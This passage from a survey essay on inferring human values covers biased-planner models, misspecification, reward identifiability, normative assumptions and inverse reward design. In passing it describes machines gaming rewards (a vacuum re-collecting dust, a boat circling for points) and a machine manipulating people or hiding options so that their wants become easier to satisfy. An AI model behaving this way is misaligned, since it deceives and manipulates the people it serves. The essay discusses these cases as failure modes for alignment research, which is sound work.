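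A model without this bias can explain Alice's path only as random error. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the nearer branch. Evans and colleagues consider many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, β and type of planner, and infer that Alice either errs a great deal or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to donuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

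The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about what someone prefers. In one test, a character chose donuts on two trips and the café on a third. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. A model that included the bias gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café. This probability rises if the model assumes that very erratic people are rare.

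False beliefs can also explain a person's choices. Suppose Beth's longer route passes a noodle shop that has closed. If she was confident it was open, her path suggests that she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her path is not evidence of whether she likes noodles.

Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain these walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the character favour the café on earlier trips, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In the second, 71 participants had no such history and wrote their own explanations. The participants and the model had the same three kinds of explanation as the most plausible, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

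The third experiment used the three trips, and 54 per cent of its 50 participants thought the character preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority and compare it with the model's 0.59. But their reported margin of error of 7 points already includes an even split, and the usual 95 per cent margin for 50 people would be about 14 points. The experiments show that people consider temptation when they explain a choice, but they are weak evidence that people will infer a preference for the option someone chose less often.

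### Learning the bias from data

The designer of a model has to choose which biases to include, and including the wrong one can be worse than including none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A model that assumes hyperbolic discounting but doesn't allow for underestimating the work might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

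Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. Its layers are modelled on repeated Bellman updates, but training can adjust them to match a biased planner. In the first version, they trained the network on tasks where they already knew what the person wanted. They then held the network fixed and, for each new task, adjusted the reward until the predictions matched the person's behaviour.

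The second version works without known rewards. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and the algorithm then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Without that first stage, the method earned less than 3 per cent of the available reward, because behaviour alone cannot show whether an action reflects a bias or a preference.

The demonstrators were simulated people moving around a grid. Six kinds made no random errors: an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated discounters, a short-sighted planner, and planners who were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Six more planned in the same ways but chose their moves with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much reward a good planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group of six.

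| Human model | Without random errors | With random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Learned, no rewards known | 87 | 86 |
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 75 | 85 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 96 | 48 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that replacing an exact planner with a neural network does more harm than good. This is true of the first column, where the exact planner did best even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. In the second column, both learned models did far better than the exact planner. An exact planner that expected the right amount of noise might have beaten them, but the comparison did not include one. The method also assumes that a person has the same bias in every task, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is a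 strong assumption.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

One might expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false when the observer knows how the person errs. They simulated biased people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time:

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
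| Choosing the best action | Use Boltzmann choice | Random errors |
| Transition probabilities | Exaggerate the likeliest outcome | Illusion of control |
| Transition probabilities | Give more weight to good outcomes | Optimism |
| Reward | Compress large amounts and magnify losses | Loss aversion |
| Reward plus future value | Count mainly the best moment | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | Shrink later rewards, or ignore them after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

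In 20 small random environments, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made a person's reward easier to infer than a rational person's. The example of the woman walking to work shows why errors can help. If she chose perfectly, and so took the park every day, an observer would learn only that the park is worth more than four minutes to her. Because she takes it on 80 per cent of days, an observer who knows her β can infer that it is worth 6.8 minutes.

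Systematic biases can also help an observer infer preferences, if they make people with different preferences act differently. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, he behaved much the same under all four, and the probability that the observer typically assigned to the true one stayed at about 0.25. When he planned only three steps ahead, he would drive off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and the probability rose to about 0.50.

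These results show what is possible with a good human model. For their main comparison, Chan and colleagues chose the most informative strength of each bias, and real people's biases may be less informative. They used simulations because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward without first assuming how that person errs.

Misunderstanding the bias harmed the observer's inferences much more than the bias itself did. When the observer treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because she has not noticed a larger one farther away. The observer then infers that she values the small reward about as much as the larger one. The observer often did better when it assumed the right type of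 bias but the wrong strength, or when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another.

### How far a wrong model can mislead

Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed human model and real behaviour *misspecification*. No human model will ever be perfect, and Hong and colleagues proved that even a small mismatch can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed model's, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They change the probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. A driver would therefore have to favour a particular angle over almost identical ones, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

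They also proved a more hopeful result:

E[‖ŵ − w*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here ŵ is the inferred set of reward weights and w* is the true set. D measures how much the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states the person visits. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting D to a quarter. The bound requires "strong log-concavity", with strength c. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

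If the person discounts the future by γ* and the model assumes γ̃, then

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. This guarantee can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.95, the bound on D is 107, which is too high to be useful.

In experiments, the errors were smaller and fell as the human model improved. One experiment used data from ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players' pooled data, treated it as the true model of a human, and gradually mixed more of it into the assumed model. The inferred reward improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the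 landing pad. The experiment also relied on having the true model to mix in, which a modeller who does not already know how people behave would lack.

Some kinds of misspecification are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable human model tolerates a mismatch only if the mismatch has the same effect on behaviour as a harmless change to the reward, such as one that preserves the ranking of policies. Assuming the wrong β meets this condition, because doubling a person's β has the same effect on their behaviour as doubling all their rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a closely related model and bounds how far such a demonstrator falls short of ideal behaviour. The bound grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is 25 times as large when the assumed noise level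 is off by 50 per cent as when it is off by 10 per cent.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can cause larger errors. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.95 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward later. If the wait is 10 steps, the later reward must be worth 1.7, but an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.97 will infer that it is worth 1.4. If the wait is 100 steps, the later reward must be worth 169, but the observer will infer 21.

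Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They reject the measure Hong and colleagues use, the distance between reward weights, because it doesn't reflect how reward functions rank policies. Doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing which policy is best, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume the data single out one reward function and assume log-concavity without establishing when it holds. Hong and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations.

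The two conclusions can be reconciled because Skalse and Abate require the error to stay small for every reward function under consideration, while Hong and colleagues bound an average error under conditions that exclude the worst cases. This average-error bound grows without limit as rewards become larger and people look further ahead. Both results suggest that a roughly correct model of human behavior is safest for short tasks with limited rewards.

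### Models trained on human choices

Engineers could also try to build more accurate human models from large collections of data. Ho and Griffiths describe how this approach overtook psychological theory in predicting choices between gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles for training, models by psychologists and economists usually beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models won. Joshua Peterson and colleagues then used more than 10,000 pairs. They expressed classic theories as constraints on a neural network. Expected utility theory, for example, makes the probability of choosing a gamble proportional to

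exp(Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ))

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ, and the network learns the utility function u. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people treat risk, also replaces pᵢ with a learned weight π(pᵢ). With all the data, an unconstrained network predicted choices better than any existing theory. A mixture of the classic theories did equally well and needed much less data.

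Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues extended this approach to many kinds of psychology experiment with Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a version of Meta's language model Llama on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models in almost every case. Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, object that a model can predict choices accurately without working as people do, and that Centaur can behave quite unlike a person outside its training tasks.

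A model can also predict people's choices without identifying their preferences. In experiments with gambles, the researchers set the payoffs, so the network learns how people respond to known rewards. Centaur predicts choices from a description of the task and has no separate variable for what the person wants, so an observer cannot simply invert it to infer preferences. Evans and colleagues give the example of a daily smoker who wants to quit. A model could predict every cigarette the person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

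*Resource rationality*, the idea that people choose as well as they can given the time and effort that thinking takes, is meant to apply more widely. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on one such theory, in which people limit how much they attend to by planning with a simplified picture of the world. Someone who steps into a puddle, for example, may have left puddles out of that picture. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of uncertain or biased people assume a fixed policy, and instead infers the rewards of someone who is still learning.

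### Whether utility functions can represent values

All these methods improve the human model but still produce a reward function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong kind of result. They criticise four assumptions that they find throughout AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values:

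- people approximately maximise a utility function;
- rational agents maximise expected utility;
- a system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences;
- a system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They begin their objection to the first assumption with the models of humans. Lists of biases depend on what psychologists have discovered so far, and learning biases from data fails without constraints on how people can err. They recommend resource rationality as a source of such constraints, but they think even a perfect account of human error would leave problems with utility functions.

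A utility function ranks every pair of options, but people's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Suppose a woman cannot decide between a year caring for her father and a year studying abroad. If the two had equal utility, adding £100 to her study grant should make her prefer to go abroad, but she may remain just as torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. If one year has a utility between 5 and 9 and the other between 6 and 10, the ranges still overlap after a small bonus, so neither year is clearly better.

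A Boltzmann model can partly reproduce this, since someone with a low β will hardly respond to £100 either. But the two descriptions have different implications for a machine meant to help her. It can pick either option if they are equally good, but may need to leave the decision to her if she cannot compare them.

Another problem is that ordinary reward functions score one step at a time, so they cannot represent some preferences about how events unfold, such as wanting coffee only after a meal. The usual solution is to include the relevant history in the state, for example by recording whether the person has eaten, but the modeller has to know which parts of the history matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention an alternative, *reward machines*, which make this memory explicit.

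Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as kindness or cruelty that a number does not capture. Hausman's account suggests a reply. He treats a preference as a total comparison, one that weighs all the relevant reasons, and a utility function can represent the result without explaining it. That is enough to predict choices among familiar options, but a machine in a new situation also needs information about the reasons. De Font-Reaulx's formula can include some of them, but it assumes that values can be measured on a common scale, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt.

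They still consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. For broader systems, they propose standards that fit the system's social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. This would change the machine's purpose, but the machine would still have to infer what people want. A good assistant walking with Alice, for example, would have to work out whether she would welcome a reminder about the café.

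Reward functions remain central to training language models. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe writing text as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a word or part of one. Only the reward function is missing, so developers have to learn it from data, including people's comparisons of different answers.

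## Why behaviour alone does not fix a person's values

The methods in the previous section infer a reward function from a limited number of actions. Even with unlimited data, an observer usually can't determine which reward function a person has. Researchers call this a problem of *identifiability*. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, even when the observer knows exactly how the person plans. If the observer doesn't know how the person plans, almost any reward function will fit the behaviour.

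### One morning walk, many rewards

Suppose a man walks to his office each morning, either directly or by way of a café. These two reward functions describe him differently:

| Step | He wants the coffee | He wants to be in the café |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | −1 | 4 |
| Café to office | 3 | −2 |
| Total for the café route | 2 | 2 |
| Home directly to office | 1 | 1 |

If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, he stops at the café on 73 per cent of mornings under either description, so we could not tell the two descriptions apart however many mornings we observed.

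Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity of this kind remains when data are unlimited. The two columns differ by what they call *potential shaping*:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, provided it gives 0 to states where the task ends. Here γ is 1, and Φ is 5 for the café and 0 elsewhere, so the second reward function adds 5 when the man enters the café and subtracts 5 when he leaves. If a person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, only this kind of change and one other leave their behaviour the same. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Even more changes leave a perfectly rational person's behaviour the same, as in the example of the walk through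 the park. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that economists found similar limits in their own models of choice.

The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question being asked. A machine planning the man's usual walk could use either column. But suppose a driver can drop him at home or at the café, and chooses the place from which the man will collect more reward. In the first column, starting at the café is worth 3 and starting at home is worth 2, so the driver should take him to the café. In the second, the café is worth −2 and home is still worth 2, so the driver should take him home.

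The same behaviour can fit different ways of dividing reward among an action's possible results, and the difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose the café has croissants on half of all mornings, and a visit is worth 2 on average. A visit might be worth 4 with croissants and 0 without, or the reverse, and the man would visit equally often. If the café starts stocking croissants every day, each visit is worth 4 in the first case and nothing in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's results have different probabilities in a new environment, behaviour in the old environment puts no limit on the action's expected reward in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's result, as the man's reward depends on the croissants.

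More varied data, such as observations of the man at several cafés, can reduce the ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows that adding demonstrations from people who choose imperfectly also shrinks the set of possible rewards. But the observer may not know what the man believes about croissants or how much he discounts the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour cannot reveal rewards, beliefs and discounting all at once without further restrictions. Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known, as when a player is trying to win a game. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that ambiguity and errors in the human model will always remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

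### When the planner is unknown

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the observer knows how the person plans. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The person's policy is π = p(R). The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

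In this argument, the observer also has perfect knowledge of the environment and of π, which is what the person would do in every situation. No real observer knows this much, but the assumption makes the argument stronger, because further observation cannot help someone who can already predict every action.

Without restrictions on how people plan, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. So whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

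The next step compares opposites. Define the planner −p as the one that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A man who takes the café route instead of the direct route could be rational, valuing the routes at 2 and 1 and choosing the higher value. He could also be anti-rational, valuing them at −2 and −1 and choosing the lower value. A machine that accepted the second description would try to keep him away from the café.

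Few people would take the anti-rational man seriously, and a natural reason is that the description seems needlessly complicated. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

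- a planner that follows π whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- the second pair with both parts negated.

Each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. In the second, Alice made no mistake when she set out for a vegetarian café and gave in to a donut, because she wanted only to do exactly what she did.

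This pair would be especially dangerous in a machine that can influence people. If the machine manipulated someone into buying a product, it would infer that the person wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that assigning even a small probability to such an inference can give the machine an incentive to replace people's wants with ones that are easier to satisfy.

The simplicity argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as negating a function are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time does not exclude the absurd pairs, though for two of the three the proof needs an extra assumption about how planners receive rewards. Requiring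 the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude these three, but not a combination that uses the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the rest.

Simplicity also does little to separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), since negating both parts takes only a few symbols, though it may do more than "comparable complexity" suggests. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so if the negation takes five bits, the longer pair is 32 times less likely. Even then, the longer pair would keep about 3 per cent of the two pairs' combined probability, despite having the exact opposite reward function, and the sensible pair may not be the shorter one.

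The last step is the weakest. To conclude that Occam's razor would choose an absurd pair over the sensible one, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the policy. They call this a conjecture and support it with three informal arguments:

- A sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
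- People's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and sometimes change when someone hears a counterargument, so behaviour does not seem to determine them.
- Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, without success.

The first argument shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for someone's behaviour might be just those two parts. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program.

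A similar argument would undermine physics. One could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but this does not usually make physicists doubt Occam's razor. The comparison is imperfect because a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any theory that predicts them correctly, whereas two reward functions can predict exactly the same actions and still lead a machine to do opposite things.

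### Six explanations for one set of bids

Armstrong also argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does. The sensible pair shows both what someone will do and how far each action falls short of what would be best for them. In the absurd pairs, the shortfall is trivial to work out, because every action is either perfect or as bad as possible. If there were a short rule for finding biases from behaviour, the sensible pair would need hardly any extra information, but nobody has found one. This is a better argument than pointing out that biases are complicated, though failing to find a rule does not prove that none exists.

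Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, gives the example of someone bidding for chocolate. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid what the chocolate is really worth to you. The auctioneer calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour", and mentions a random high or low number before each sale. Suppose the person bids as follows:

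| Chocolate | After a high number | After a low number |
|---|---|---|
| Milk ("sweet") | £7 | £5 |
| Dark ("sour") | £5 | £3 |

The obvious explanation is that milk is worth £6 to him and dark £4, and that he has an *anchoring bias*, which pulls his bids £1 towards the number he has just heard. But he might instead enjoy naming prices close to recent numbers, and the enjoyment might be worth £1 to him. Or dark might be worth £6 and milk £4, with the word "sweet" adding £2 to his bid and "sour" taking £2 away. The words could have this effect through another bias, or because he really enjoys chocolate more when someone calls it sweet. There are six combinations:

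| Prefers | Effect of the number | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Enjoyment | None |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Enjoyment |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Enjoyment |

All six explanations produce the same bids. A friend who wants to give him chocolate in a plain wrapper should choose milk under the first two explanations and dark under the other four.

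Armstrong argues that more experiments would not settle which explanation is right. The auctioneer could call dark chocolate "savoury", or let the bidder choose the number. Given the choice, a rational bidder who enjoys matching numbers might ask for a low one, so that he can enjoy himself while bidding less, while a bidder with an anchoring bias might pick a number at random. But one can always explain a random pick as rational by adding another reward, this time for picking numbers at random. That reward seems absurd to us because we already assume that people want money and don't care about random numbers.

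He also claims that full rationality will always be the simpler explanation of the data. This is doubtful, since adding a new reward for every experiment also makes an explanation longer. Experiments can narrow down a fixed list of explanations, but they cannot settle the question if someone can keep adding to the list.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves results of both kinds for simulated users who learn which options succeed. Suppose a user recognises 80 per cent of successes but mistakes 20 per cent of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 90 per cent of the time will seem to succeed 74 per cent of the time. The user will behave exactly like someone who sees every result correctly and whose option succeeds 74 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell the two apart.

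Confirmation bias is easier to detect, at least if the observer can intervene. In this model, the more confident users are in an option, the more often they mistake its failures for successes. If the observer makes the option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start will probably keep choosing it. The test can fail if the bias does not depend on confidence. It also compares only two kinds of user, and a real person might keep choosing a failing option because she likes it for some other reason.

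### Regret and other statements

Inferring values from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which behaviour reveals values and which is error. These assumptions cannot come from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. The methods in the previous section rely on such assumptions. For example, Shah and colleagues' algorithm for learning biases without known rewards worked only if it began by assuming a nearly optimal planner.

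One possible assumption is that people mean it when they express regret. If Alice says "I shouldn't have eaten that donut", this assumption rules out the possibility that she wanted the donut and only enjoys sounding virtuous. It doesn't rule out an anti-rational Alice who prefers the café, wants to hide this, and fails. To rule her out, the observer needs more evidence, such as whether Alice avoids the donut shop next time, and must also favour simple explanations across many such cases.

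People also express regret they do not feel, for instance out of politeness. Sincere regret can be mistaken too. Someone may regret turning down a bad bet when the horse wins, though refusing was the right decision, and someone who regrets missing a party may overestimate how much she would have enjoyed it. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on these proposals, distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision, and treats the second kind as a reason to see oneself as partly irrational. A machine would still need a way to determine when to trust each kind, and a long list of exceptions would bring back much of the complexity that the assumption was supposed to avoid. A machine designed only to minimise regret could also succeed by keeping people from finding out what they had missed.

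An observer could use everything people say about their values, but people lie, mislead and misunderstand themselves. Training a machine to recognise unreliable statements would require labelled examples, and those labels are also human statements. The essay suggests first teaching the machine to recognise the emotions and stories that people consider important, then letting it ask questions and interpret their answers. This might work better in practice, but the essay acknowledges that it still depends on human judgement.

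Looking inside a person's head would not avoid the problem either. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. She decides to stay in, which is consistent with two goals that are opposite in this hand. She may want to win the money, and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. An observer could tell which by seeing whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, but would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

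### Human agreement as the standard

People often agree when they interpret one another's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers as well as machines, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. A machine could adopt those assumptions by treating people's judgements of one another as evidence of what they value. The models of theory of mind from earlier sections would then describe how people interpret behaviour and also help to decide which interpretation is correct.

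Under this standard, matching human judgement and being correct are nearly the same thing. It works well for the chocolate auction, since hardly anyone thinks people value paying a price close to a random number. The essay suggests this is because people understand themselves as having a few important emotions and preferences, and dismiss small, isolated ones as quirks. It compares anchoring with a seller insulting or complimenting the buyer, and with the same behaviour during a broadcast. The buyer's bids might change by the same amount in all three cases, but the essay classifies the effect of anchoring as a bias, the effect of the broadcast insult or compliment as perfectly rational, and the effect of the one that isn't broadcast as something in between. These classifications are one writer's intuitions, not survey results. De Font-Reaulx wants a machine to represent why people value things,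 which could support the same judgement about anchoring, since paying a price close to a random number usually serves nothing else a person cares about.

Agreement is less helpful in harder cases. Evans and colleagues' participants split almost evenly over whether the character who kept giving in to donuts preferred the café. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When interpretations differ, someone has to decide whose counts. Most people might think a woman who keeps refusing promotions lacks confidence, when in fact she values her evenings. Her own view may deserve more weight, but if Carruthers is right, it is also an interpretation.

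People can also agree and be wrong. Wu and colleagues' participants sometimes misjudged what Grace believed about the white powder, which the researchers could tell because the story stated her belief. If human agreement defined what someone values, a shared mistake about their values would count as correct. It seems better to treat agreement as evidence that other evidence can outweigh, though deciding how to weigh the two requires a further normative assumption.

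### Assumptions from psychology and text

These assumptions may not need to be written out by hand. Psychologists have documented many biases, and language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so a model trained on this text may already treat anchoring as a bias. This is a good answer to the worry that the assumptions are too complicated to specify. But writing is also behaviour, so using it as evidence requires assuming that people often mean what they write, and the text contains the same disagreements about what is rational.

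Some recent methods build in assumptions of this kind. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, although by the paper's own account its memory model is probably too simple for real people. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model's common-sense knowledge to infer from a demonstration and an instruction which features of a situation matter. This helps when several reward functions fit the demonstration.

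Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to judge whether a person's choice between two answers reflects a bias. They then set β separately for each choice:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the estimated probability that the choice reflects a bias, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes θ. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05. The method therefore gives almost no weight to choices that look biased. This adjustment made models trained mostly on biased choices more likely to prefer the unbiased answer.

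The experiment simulated the biased choices, using questions for which the researchers had already identified a less biased answer. It therefore tested whether a language model can recognise errors that psychologists agree on, which is easier than deciding whether a disputed choice is an error. Even so, the model's judgements were sometimes backwards for a whole type of bias. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to correct them.

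Researchers cannot check an inferred reward against a real person's true one, so in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) told language models what to care about. They used 24 profiles that gave different priorities to the models' own payoffs, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these goals conflicted. The researchers inferred the models' preferences and decision errors together, allowing for short-sightedness, repeated actions and occasional random choices.

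The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, but the details varied between games and between language models. Allowing for errors also predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose which kinds of error to include. The language models also may not have followed their instructions, so a mismatch between the instructions and the inferred preferences could come from either the inference or the language model.

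## Inverse reward design, or treating a stated objective as evidence

People can also say what they want, and the most explicit way to tell a machine is to write a reward function. But the function a designer writes, called a proxy reward, tends to leave something out. King Midas made this mistake when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that this would include his food. Researchers call the harm caused by such an omission a *negative side effect*. In *reward hacking*, a machine scores well without doing what the designer intended. For example, a vacuum cleaner might eject its dust so that it can collect it again, or a boat in a racing game might circle for points and never finish.

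In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a machine treat the proxy reward, the one its designer wrote, as evidence about the true reward. In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for arriving quickly, penalises grass, and never thinks of lava. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive through lava. One that uses inverse reward design takes into account that Alice tested her reward on maps without lava, so the reward doesn't show how she feels about lava.

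### A model of the designer

The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to behaviour they consider good in the environments they have in mind. This is another forward model of a person, but the action it predicts is writing a reward function. Alice predicts how the robot would behave on the training map under each proxy she could write, compares the results with what she wants, and usually picks a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said so.

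The reward is again a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a path. If Alice's true weights are w* and the training environment is M, the probability that she writes the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature when a robot follows w̃ in M, and β sets how good Alice is at designing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for any candidate w is

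P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · φ′)

The sum runs over all the proxies Alice could have written, and φ′ is the behaviour that each would produce.

Suppose the training map has a dirt path of six cells and a shortcut of four cells, two of them grass. Each step gives a reward of −1, β is 1, and Alice can give grass an extra weight of 0, −2 or −5. She writes −2. A robot would take the shortcut if she wrote 0, and the dirt path if she wrote −2 or −5. The three possible true weights start out equally likely.

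| True weight of grass | Shortcut | Dirt path | Probability that Alice writes −2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.107 | 0.099 |
| −2 | −8 | −6 | 0.468 | 0.436 |
| −5 | −14 | −6 | 0.500 | 0.465 |

In the second row, for instance, the probability is exp(−6) / (exp(−8) + exp(−6) + exp(−6)). Although Alice wrote −2, the posterior slightly favours −5. This is because the robot stays on the dirt with either number, and someone who hates grass more is less likely to write 0 by mistake.

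The numerator is exp(−6) in every row, because a robot that follows Alice's reward never touches grass. All the information about grass therefore comes from Z, which compares what Alice wrote with what she could have written. Z is the hard part to compute. Weights can normally take any value, so the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies, each of which requires solving a planning problem. The integral must also be recalculated for each candidate w.

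Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies, plans a route for each, and adds up only those terms. They found that it helped to include the candidate w among the samples. The other replaces the proxies Alice could have written with the paths the robot could have taken:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

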